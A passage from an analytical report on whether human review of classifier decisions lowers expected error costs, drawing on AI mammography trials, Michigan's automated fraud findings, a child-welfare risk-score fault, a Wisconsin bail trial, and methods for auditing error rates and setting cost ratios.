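Every 1,000 extra human readings after the AI's prevent about 80 false recalls and find 0.1 more cancers, or one more for every 10,000 women. Review reduces both kinds of error, so if it were free it would lower the expected cost at any cost ratio. If a missed cancer costs 100 times as much as a false recall, the gain formula gives a break-even price per reading of about 9% of the cost of a false recall. About eight of those nine percentage points come from preventing false recalls.

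When the first reader is human, a second radiologist instead finds about 0.4 more cancers and adds about nine false recalls. Even if the second reading is free, it lowers the expected cost only when a missed cancer costs more than about 23 times as much as a false recall. Two radiologists find 0.3 more cancers and make 40 fewer false recalls than the AI followed by a radiologist, but they need twice as many human readings.

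The third row is the least favorable to the AI. It compares a radiologist working alone with the AI followed by a radiologist, which takes the same number of human readings. The radiologist alone finds almost as many cancers and makes about 49 fewer false recalls. Using the AI's marks would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were roughly 900 times as bad as a false recall. However, different radiologists did the first and second readings, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap. The researchers also set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and a stricter threshold might have worked better for the AI and radiologist together.

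### How far to trust those figures

The 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from 76.1% to 91.2%. Sensitivity after review was 85.2%, well inside that interval, so the study does not establish that review found more cancers. If we hold the figure after review fixed, review could have found anywhere from 0.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 0.5 more. The evidence that review reduced false recalls is stronger. Specificity after review was 79.5%, above the AI's interval of 66.8% to 76.3%, which implies 32 to 127 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women. These ranges are rough because the figures after review are also uncertain and come from the same images.

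Cancer was also far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, affecting 95 of the 440 breasts. Reweighting the results to a prevalence of 0.6% adjusts for the number of cancers, but not for any change in how the radiologists judged the images. The research on rare targets suggests that people who see cancer this often will report it on weaker evidence. The radiologists also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which usually help them recognise a harmless feature that has been there for years.

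The false recall rates are therefore much higher than a real programme would accept. In the Danish programme described below, first readers recalled about 23 of every 1,000 healthy women. A reviewer checking an AI system with that rate could prevent at most 23 false recalls, not 80.

### Which decisions the second readers changed

Sossavi and colleagues published counts for the AI-first and radiologist-first readings together, and these give all four reviewer rates:

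| First reader's decision | Number | Changed by the second reader | Reviewer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 316 | 13 (4%) | a1 = 0.96 |
| False flag | 394 | 193 (49%) | a0 = 0.51 |
| Miss | 52 | 20 (38%) | b1 = 0.38 |
| Correct clearance | 998 | 55 (6%) | b0 = 0.06 |

The rates are approximate. First readers wrongly flagged 28% of healthy breasts according to the counts, but about 22% according to the separate averages for the AI and the radiologists. Taken at face value, the rates give the second readers a d′ of about 1.7 on flagged cases and 1.3 on cleared ones. The reviewer in the running example is noticeably better at both, with 2.1 and 2.3.

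Second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. Most of the cancers in these cases were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Dismissals like these offset some of the misses that second readers found, which helps explain why sensitivity hardly rose after the AI.

The second readers did not simply defer to the AI. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. Their success depended on the kind of mistake. They dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. If an upgrade removed the AI's mistakes about calcium, the remaining false marks would be harder to dismiss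 on average, and the reviewers' a0 would rise.

### Arbitrators see only the disputed cases

A reviewer's published error rates can mislead if the reviewer sees an unusual set of cases. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, and a third, the arbitrator, settled disagreements. Doctors diagnosed 2,033 cancers, either after a recall or before the next screening.

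| Reader | Screenings read | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 249,402 | 63.5% | 97.7% |
| Second reader | 249,402 | 67.8% | 98.0% |
| Arbitrator | 7,438 | 91.2% | 52.5% |
| Final decision | 249,402 | 74.0% | 97.8% |

The arbitrators appear far better than the first readers at finding cancer and far worse at clearing healthy women. Both differences largely reflect which cases went to arbitration, as Kühl and colleagues recognise for the low specificity. A cancer normally reached the arbitrator only if one of the first two readers had flagged it. The published rates imply that both readers missed about 495 cancers, which the arbitrators' 91.2% sensitivity excludes. Every healthy woman in the disputed group had already looked suspicious to one radiologist, and the women who were easy to clear did not go to arbitration. About 5.5% of the disputed cases were cancers,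 compared with 0.8% of all screenings.

We can measure what the extra readers contributed by comparing the final decision with the first reader's. Per 1,000 women, the second reader and arbitrator together found about 0.9 more cancers and prevented about one false recall, using about 1,030 extra readings. Applying the arbitrators' rates to everyone in the cost formula would give a misleading 475 false recalls per 1,000 healthy women, when the programme actually had about 22.

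That gain came from people reviewing another person's readings, and the AI system in the Danish study took no part in the decisions. Kühl and colleagues ran it afterwards on the same images. At a threshold that matched the first readers' specificity, its sensitivity was 62.6%, almost the same as theirs. But the AI and the first readers disagreed on 23% of the cancers. The AI flagged 117 of the 558 cancers that appeared between screenings, while the first readers flagged 39. Two systems with nearly the same sensitivity and specificity can therefore make different mistakes, and the same reviewer could help more after one than after the other.

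### When arbitration discards correct flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what people do with the AI's extra findings. In the records of 45,602 women from two British screening centres, they replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The researchers counted a woman as positive if she was diagnosed with cancer within the following 39 months, including at the next screening, so the sensitivities look low.

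| | Sensitivity before arbitration | Sensitivity after | Specificity before arbitration | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts as a recall, so the first row doesn't describe the AI alone. Arbitration lowered both the TPR and the FPR, as checking flags usually does. With the AI as second reader, it prevented about 3,860 false recalls but dismissed flags on about 117 cancers. Excluding the cost of the arbitrators' time, arbitration therefore lowered the expected cost if a missed cancer costs less than about 33 times as much as a false recall.

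That limit is probably too low. Doctors originally found about four in five of the lost cancers between screenings or at the next screening, so recalling these women might not have led to an immediate diagnosis. The researchers also knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women whom the AI had correctly recalled and the arbitrators had cleared. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a doctor who followed up the mark might have found nothing.

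Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. Before arbitration, the AI and first reader together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The AI and first reader still matched two human readers on both final rates within the study's margin of five percentage points. Warren and colleagues estimate that using the AI cut reading time by 40%, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

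Earlier mammograms gave the arbitrators information that the AI did not use. Readers in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, also had earlier mammograms. The AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review, and readers dismissed more than half after looking at the earlier images. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Compared with no additional review, this step added 44 false recalls and 1,345 readings, or four false recalls and 122 readings for each cancer found. Counting the cancers among the women who were not recalled would require later follow-up.

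An eye-screening study also found that people corrected false alarms more reliably than misses. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated arbitration with labels that three specialists had recorded independently. When the AI and one specialist disagreed, another specialist's label decided the case. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, arbitration corrected between 64% and 94% of the AI's false positives but only 3% to 30% of its misses. Sensitivity was 92.9% for the AI alone and between 84.2% and 95.0% with arbitration, depending on which specialists took part. The comparison favours the specialists, because they also helped set the correct answers.

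### What the Swedish trial compared

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of the largest completed randomized trial of AI in breast screening, which included 105,934 women in Sweden. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Because radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, the trial did not compare AI alone with AI plus human review.

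| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% drop in cancers between screenings was not. The drop did meet the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary double reading. In an interim analysis, AI support had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Because AI-supported reading found more cancers with the same specificity and less reading, its expected cost is lower than that of double reading at any cost ratio, unless the AI itself is expensive.

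Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the other group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group. The groups were almost the same size, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within the two years of follow-up. Finding them early may have helped these women, but some may never have caused harm, so sensitivity needs to be interpreted with care. The cost formula assigns the same value to every detected cancer, which overstates the benefit if many of them were harmless.

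The trial measured what AI adds to radiologists' screening, but it can't show what radiologists add to AI because no group of women received the AI's decision alone. Its results are equally compatible with an AI that does better without radiologists and one that does much worse. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying that the trial does not support replacing staff with AI. That is correct, but without an AI-only group, no result could have supported replacing staff. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

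### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and impose penalties. The program settled many cases on its own and referred others to staff. After complaints that it was accusing honest people, the state re-examined the program's findings.

| | Fully automatic findings | Findings with some staff involvement |
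|---|---|---|
| Early results | 20,965 of 22,427 reversed (93%) | 6,872 of 14,454 reversed (47.5%) |
| Final results, August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The early count of automatic findings comes from the Associated Press (2017). The early figure for cases with staff involvement, from May 2017, is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final results are in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The well-known 93% figure was too high for the automatic findings as a whole. If the final total includes the early batch, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

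All these percentages are shares of flags, so they correspond to one minus the positive predictive value, not to the false positive rate (FPR). Calculating the FPR requires the number of honest cases the program checked. The agency reversed about 34,000 automatic findings, which would be an FPR of 3.4% if the program had checked a million honest cases and 34% if it had checked 100,000.

The fall from 85% to 44% may not be due to the staff, because the two groups of cases differed from the start. The program referred some cases to investigators and settled others itself. The odds that a finding was correct were about seven times as high when staff had been involved. In flagged-only review, that factor would equal a1/a0 if both groups had started with the same share of real fraud. The re-examination also covered only people who had received a penalty. It left out any case that an investigator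 dismissed, so a1 and a0 cannot be calculated. It also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken to appeal.

The state also did not look for fraud among the claims that the program had cleared. The true positive rate is therefore unknown with or without staff, and so is the number of frauds that investigators wrongly let go. The figures are still useful for deciding whether to act on a finding. By the threshold rule, a penalty that is correct 15% of the time lowers the expected cost only if missing a fraud is at least 5.7 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. For findings that involved staff, missing a fraud has to be only about 0.8 times as bad. Many people would consider falsely accusing an unemployed person of fraud worse than missing a fraud, and by that standard even the findings that involved staff were barely acceptable.

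In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. By May 2017, 72% of the reversals in the staff group came from the agency's faulty practice of spreading a person's wages evenly over a quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they were claiming benefits. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, so some of the reversed cases may have been real fraud.

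The averaged wages may also help explain why so many errors remained when staff were involved, since an investigator who relies on the same misleading figure as the program is likely to make the same mistake. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency changed its decision after reaching the claimant and learning something new. The agency told Michigan Public's *State review* that since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud determination and contacted the claimant or employer when they need more information.

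### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what reviewers can do when they have information the classifier lacks. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was in the top bands, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

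The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Testing this with an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant showing workers false risk scores for real children.

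Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all the cases that carried it and in 43% of those that carried it only because of wrong data. The 34% includes the wrong labels, so workers must have overridden the right ones slightly less often than that. They could tell wrong labels from right ones, but not well. The two rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.25, compared with 1.7 for the second radiologists on flagged cases. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, although the requirement applied to right and wrong labels alike.

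Workers did better when the fault had made a family look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When the corrected data would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about the same share of cases however low the displayed score was.

The investigations suggest that these choices were sound. In the same band of scores, more than half of the investigated families with an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. This evidence is useful because a "wrong" score here is only one that differed from the model's corrected output, which can also be wrong about a child. However, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that workers closed.

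De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the result, which fits the theory of correlated evidence described earlier. Workers had heard the call and could open the administrative records, where the correct data still appeared. They had also learned to judge cases before the score existed, so newer staff may not do as well.

But this fault was an unusually favourable test of human review, because the workers knew some of the data that the software had lost. Once the county repaired the queries, the model had those data too, and the workers' remaining advantage was mostly what they learned from the call. Their corrections are therefore better evidence of how much review helps when inputs are broken than of how much it helps when the model works properly.

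Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) published a fuller analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They caution that the fault did not affect cases at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. After adjusting for the corrected score, the type of allegation and the worker, they also estimate that a wrong mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation. That estimate is imprecise and did not meet their standard for statistical significance, but it suggests that wrong labels still influenced people who had better information.

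Researchers have since tested similar tools in randomized trials. In the trial described in *Better Together?* (2025), teams consulted the score only after hearing the full account of the call read aloud. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Like the Swedish trial, the Northampton trial measured the effect of adding a score to people's decisions and had no group in which the score alone determined the decision.

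## How can the error rates and the cost ratio be established for a real system?

An organisation has to measure the rates in the break-even formulas on its own cases, because figures from elsewhere may reflect a different prevalence, threshold or screen design. It needs the prevalence, the classifier's TPR and FPR, the reviewer's confirmation and reversal rates on the cases they receive, and the review price. The price is the easiest to find, since it comes mostly from timesheets and pay. The other figures require an audit, in which somebody determines the correct answer for a case by a more reliable method than the classifier or the reviewer uses, such as a full investigation of an insurance claim.

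For the running example, the table shows roughly how many randomly chosen cases an auditor would have to investigate to estimate each rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Rate | Value in the example | Cases to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 300 flagged |
| False flags that the reviewer confirms (a0) | 20% | 340 flagged |
| Correct flags that the reviewer confirms (a1) | 90% | 515 flagged |
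| Classifier's TPR | 90% | 480 flagged and 6,200 cleared |
| Misses that the reviewer reverses (b1) | 50% | 179,000 cleared |

The audit of flags also gives the FPR quite accurately, because the organisation already knows how many cases the classifier flagged. Adding the correct flags to the estimated misses and dividing by the total number of cases gives the prevalence.

### Why misses are hard to count

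Only 20 of the 9,330 cleared cases are positive, or one in 467. An auditor would therefore have to investigate about 4,700 cleared cases to find 10 misses. The estimate would still be rough, because finding 10 is compatible with 10 to 37 misses per 10,000 cases, which puts the TPR between 0.83 and 0.95. An audit of 300 cleared cases would find no misses more than half the time, and that result is compatible with a TPR as low as 0.66.

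The auditor also has to be extremely accurate. An auditor who wrongly called 1% of negatives positive would report about 57 misses in 4,700 cleared cases instead of 10, and the TPR would appear to be about 0.61. A second auditor can correct this by checking only those 57 cases.

Many organisations never audit cleared cases. *Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which an operator investigates only cases that score above a threshold and so cannot know how many positives fall below it.

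### Sampling flagged and cleared cases separately

Most auditors can save effort with a *stratified* sample, which takes a chosen number of cases from each group and then scales the findings up to the group's full size. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how many flagged and cleared cases to take. If p1 is the share of flags that are correct, p0 the share of cleared cases that are misses, and n1 and n0 the numbers audited, the 95% margin of error for the TPR is approximately

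1.96 × TPR × (1 − TPR) × √[(1 − p1)/(n1·p1) + (1 − p0)/(n0·p0)]

When misses are rare, p0 is tiny and the last term dominates, so the margin is small only if n0 is large. Shang and colleagues applied the formula to classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel and invoices. One classifier flagged about 4% of all messages and caught 67% of the messages that belonged to its category. Estimating both its precision and its TPR to within five percentage points required a sample of 307 flagged messages and 4,410 cleared ones. For another classifier, which flagged almost a third of all messages, a sample of 447 messages was enough. Sampling extra flagged cases improves the precision estimate a lot and usually makes the TPR estimate only slightly worse.

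The classifier's scores can reduce the work further. Under the two-normal model, about 16 of the 20 misses in the running example are among the 1,490 cleared cases with the highest scores. An auditor who samples from that group finds an average of one miss in every 91 cases, and so needs about 910 cases to find 10. The other 7,840 cleared cases contain only about four misses if the model is right, but a real classifier may give near-zero scores to cases it should flag, such as a new kind of fraud. The audit therefore also has to include a random sample of the low-scoring cases.

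### Auditing only the decisions that review changes

An organisation can often decide whether to keep a reviewer without knowing the TPR. If the reviewer sees only flags, review changes neither the 20 misses nor the flags the reviewer confirms, so both cancel out of the comparison. Only the 410 overturned flags affect the difference in error costs, so the organisation needs to know how many of them were correct.

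Suppose an auditor investigates all 410 and finds that 18, or 4.4%, were true positives. Allowing for chance, the long-run share could be between 2.8% and 6.8%. At k = 0.1, the break-even cost ratio is then between about 11 and 29, so a single batch is enough to show that review lowers the expected cost at r = 10. The auditor can use the same audit of flags to compare the reviewer with a stricter threshold, because every case that threshold would clear is already among the flags. The auditor also needs to check cleared cases when the alternatives include a looser threshold or a review of clearances.

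### Seeded test cases

The last row of the first table shows that random audits cannot realistically measure how often a reviewer catches misses. Organisations can instead use *seeded* cases, which have known answers and which a manager slips into the reviewer's ordinary work. With 96 seeded misses, an organisation could estimate b1 to within 10 percentage points, while a random audit would need about 45,000 cleared cases to do as well. The seeds should be closed cases, so that a wrong answer harms nobody.

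Seeding has several weaknesses. Adding 96 positives to one batch of 9,330 cleared cases would raise the share of positives from 0.2% to 1.2%, and people tend to catch more positives when positives are more common. Spreading the seeds over five batches would keep the share near 0.4%. The choice of seeds matters even more. If a manager relabels correct flags as clearances, the reviewer will probably find them easier to catch than real misses, because whatever made the classifier miss a case may also mislead a person. Misses found through earlier audits or complaints are better seeds, although they leave out the kinds of miss that nobody has discovered. Reviewers may also recognise a test case and take more care over it. Seeding does not measure how many misses the classifier makes, so the organisation still has to audit real cleared cases.

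### When the decision hides the truth

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, explains why estimating the missing outcomes from those of similar people who were released can fail.

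Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, releases 70, of whom 14 are arrested again, and jails the other 30. If the judge chose whom to jail at random, about six of the 30 would also have been arrested after release, and the other 24 jailings were false positives. But if the judge noticed something that the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse, perhaps 20 of the 30 would have been arrested, and only 10 of the jailings were false positives. The records are consistent with either number of false positives.

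One remedy uses differences in leniency between judges. In a 2018 study described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues examined a court system that assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges released some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could observe how such people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. In their simulations, following a machine-learning algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

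Which errors stay hidden depends on the system. In the bail example, a positive decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct, so false positives are hard to count. In insurance, the company pays cleared claims without investigating them, so false negatives are hard to count.

### The bail trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial can avoid part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail, which is money the person must deposit to be released. The alternative is a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit.

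The algorithm in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal history. It scores the risk that a person will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation for each of 1,891 first arrests but showed it to the judge in only a random half of the cases. A positive is a person who would commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released on a signature bond. Unnecessary cash bail is a false positive, and a signature bond for someone who then does either is a false negative.

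The counts of agreement come from a preprint of the same title by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| Judge's decision and algorithm's recommendation | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge cash bail, algorithm signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
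| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Advice raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5% of cases. Judges set cash bail about as often as before, in 25% to 26% of cases, so the advice mainly changed which defendants received cash bail.

The researchers could count misses in both halves of the trial because they could see what released people did. They could not count false positives, but they could calculate how much the advice changed their number. Chance decided who saw the advice, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble is the same in both halves, apart from random variation. Each of those people is either a true negative or a false positive, so if the share of one rises, the share of the other must fall by the same amount.

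Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each half, and 750 people in each would stay out of trouble. If judges without advice release 600 of them and judges with advice release 620, the advice has removed 20 false positives. The answer would be the same if the unknown total were 700 or 800. The change in expected cost is therefore

C_FN × (change in misses) − C_FP × (change in true negatives)

with both changes measured as shares of all cases. This works only if the advice affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision, which would not be true if, for example, a judge told someone about their risk score. It also assumes that advice in one case does not influence the judge in the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

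For new crimes, the advice had no statistically significant effect on the share of wrong decisions, on misses or on false positives. The best rule the researchers found for deciding when to show the advice limited it to a few high-risk people and reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

The trial can only bound how the algorithm would perform alone, because no group received its decision without a judge. Where the judge and the algorithm agreed, replacing the judge would change nothing, so the comparison depends on the disagreements. In cases where judges had no advice, they released 195 people whom the algorithm would not have, and those people's behaviour is known. For another 89 people, only the judge wanted cash bail, and nobody can know what they would have done on a signature bond.

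Suppose 50 of the 195 were arrested again. The algorithm would have avoided those 50 misses but added 145 false positives. If none of the other 89 would have been arrested again, releasing them would remove 89 false positives, and the algorithm would make six more errors than the judge. If all 89 would have been arrested again, releasing them would add 89 misses, and the algorithm would make 184 more errors than the judge. The real calculation also uses the cases where judges saw the advice. Those judges released more of the people whom the algorithm would have released, which narrows the range.

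The algorithm alone would have produced clearly more false positives than judges alone, while the difference in misses was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested which system was favoured at different cost ratios. They express the cost of a false positive as a multiple of the cost of a miss, which is 1/r in this report's notation.

| Outcome | How common it was | Judges alone preferred when a false positive costs at least | Equivalent cost ratio |
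|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 18% | 1.63 times a miss | r of 0.61 or less |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 times a miss | r of 0.56 or less |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 times a miss | r of 2.9 or less |

At higher values of r, such as when a missed violent crime is considered 10 times as bad as unnecessary bail, the data do not show which system is better. The algorithm alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from a false positive being a hundredth as bad as a miss to a hundred times as bad.

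These are interim results for a simple points system, from about 40% of the trial's cases. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same inputs, but neither result is much evidence about how a better algorithm would perform. The analysis also counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and offends anyway.

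### The comparison that a reviewer requires

The bail trial, like the Swedish mammography trial, randomized whether people had an algorithm's help with their decisions. A reviewer's value depends on how judges with advice compare with the algorithm alone, and the trial can only bound that difference because it did not randomize that comparison. Judges with advice did better than the algorithm when false positives were costly, but the results were ambiguous for white arrestees and for male arrestees.

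The direct test is to let a random share of the classifier's decisions take effect without review. The method that gives the exact effect of advice would then give that of the reviewer. A court may be unable to do this for legal reasons, but an insurer or an email provider usually can.

Sometimes no randomization is necessary. If the Wisconsin judges could only soften the algorithm's recommendations, as in flagged-only review, every overturned recommendation would lead to a release, and the researchers could see how it turned out. They can observe the outcomes of all 162 cases in which judges with advice were more lenient than the algorithm, but not of the 70 in which they were harsher. In bail decisions, the review of flags is therefore easy to evaluate and the review of clearances is hard. In fraud detection, the reverse is true. When a reviewer overturns a flag, the insurer pays the claim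 and stops looking, so it has to deliberately investigate a sample of those claims.

### Setting the cost ratio

An audit cannot measure how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. Where the losses are mostly financial, accounts are a good place to start. If a typical undetected fraud costs an insurer $1,000, wrongly rejecting an honest claim costs $100 in complaints and lost customers, and a 12-minute review costs $10, then r = 10 and k = 0.1, as in the running example. But the insurer's accounts leave out most of the harm to the honest claimant. Including that harm raises the cost of a false positive, which lowers both r and k.

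Health services often measure harm in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of life in poor health as less than a full year. If a missed cancer took away half a year of healthy life on average, and the distress of a false recall was equivalent to losing 0.002 of a year, the cost ratio r would be 250. The harm from a false recall is much harder to estimate than the harm from a missed cancer, and halving the estimate for a false recall would double r.

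A third approach is to ask decision-makers for the probability at which they would act and infer the ratio from it, as with the ovarian tumour model. People find this easier than estimating the cost of an error, but their answers may be inconsistent. If a manager would investigate a claim at a 10% chance of fraud, the implied ratio is 9. The analyst can check this by asking how many honest customers the manager would investigate to catch one fraud, and discuss the difference if the answer is three.

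Inferring the ratio from past decisions is less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the difficulty the *omitted payoff* problem. A judge who jails someone may be thinking of punishment or deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime, so one cannot tell from the decision how the judge weighs the two errors. They also note that judges disagree about the ratio for ideological reasons, since stricter judges care more about misses and lenient ones care more about false positives. The disagreement would be just as political if one averaged their views.

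In such cases, analysts can report the break-even ratio and leave the judgement to an accountable body, such as a legislature, a regulator or a hospital board. For the running example, they would report that checking flags lowers the expected cost unless a missed fraud is more than 18 times as bad as a wrongly rejected claim. The body's members can then decide whether the ratio is above 18 without agreeing on its exact value.

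Departments that estimate the cost ratio r differently often do not need to agree. Suppose the insurer's finance department puts r at 5 and its fraud team puts it at 12. Checking flags at the original threshold saves the equivalent of 235 false positives per 10,000 cases at the first ratio and 109 at the second. It also costs less than the best threshold without review when r is between about 4 and 15, so both estimates lead to the same decision. If the legal department proposes 30, checking flags adds the equivalent of 215 false positives per 10,000 cases, and the disagreement affects the decision.

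The same approach works for uncertainty in the error rates. The audit of 410 overturned flags put the break-even ratio between 11 and 29. The fraud team's ratio of 12 is just inside that range, so the audit does not quite settle whether review lowers the expected cost. Auditing four batches with the same results would settle it, because the range would narrow to between 14 and 23, which excludes 12.

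### Costs that differ between people and groups

A single cost ratio may not fit everyone, because the same error can harm some people more than others. A wrongly delayed payment may be a nuisance for one claimant and mean eviction for another. The expected-cost test can account for this if the organisation adds up the costs of the actual errors instead of multiplying their number by an average. In the running example, the reviewer wrongly overturns 18 correct flags. If these errors cost $1,000 each, they total $18,000, and review saves $14,500 overall. If large frauds tend to have the best paperwork, the 18 errors may average $3,000 each, and review then loses $21,500.

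Differences between groups are harder to deal with, because review can lower the total cost while distributing it less equally. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the insurer's customers, and the classifier's FPR is 5% for both groups. The reviewer removes 350 of the 392 false flags in the larger group but only 42 of the 98 in the smaller one. The FPR falls to 0.5% for the larger group and 2.9% for the smaller one, so honest members of the smaller group are now more than five times as likely as those of the larger group to have a claim rejected.

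An organisation can set a limit on such gaps and choose the arrangement with the lowest expected cost within that limit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups differ in prevalence, an imperfect classifier cannot in general have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags in every group. The organisation therefore has to choose which gap to limit, and it cannot use expected cost to decide which kind of equality matters more.

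Comparing error rates by group also takes many more cases. In the bail trial, the algorithm alone made significantly more wrong decisions about new crimes than judges alone did for non-white arrestees, but the comparison was inconclusive for white arrestees. Only about 150 of the 1,891 cases involved non-white women, so the trial provided little evidence about them.

### Rare disasters

A few extreme errors can cost more than all the ordinary ones combined. Suppose a typical miss costs 10, but one miss in 1,000 costs 100,000, perhaps because it lets a criminal network into the system. The average cost of a miss is then about 110. At k = 0.1, that average makes checking clearances worthwhile and checking flags a mistake. If only one miss in 10,000 is so costly, the average is about 20, and neither check is worthwhile.

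Audits will not establish how often a miss leads to a disaster. The reviewer wrongly rejects 18 true positives per batch, so if one miss in 1,000 led to a disaster, the 180 misses in ten batches would have only about a 16% chance of including one. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as industry-wide losses or an analysis of how a disaster could happen.

If the evidence about a possible disaster is good, the cost of a miss should include it. If the evidence is poor, a fixed rule may work better. For example, an insurer could require two people to approve any payment above $1 million, whatever the classifier's score. Expected cost can then guide decisions about the remaining cases. Average cost is a poor guide to losses that an organisation could not survive, because the organisation would not be there to benefit from later savings.

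### Review as a right

People may also have a claim to human review whether or not it reduces errors. *Better Together?*, a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, gives three reasons for human oversight: it can correct errors and bias, it makes a person answerable for the decision, and it allows for empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings. The expected-cost test covers the first reason but not the second. It covers some of the third if review leads to better decisions about people in unusual circumstances.

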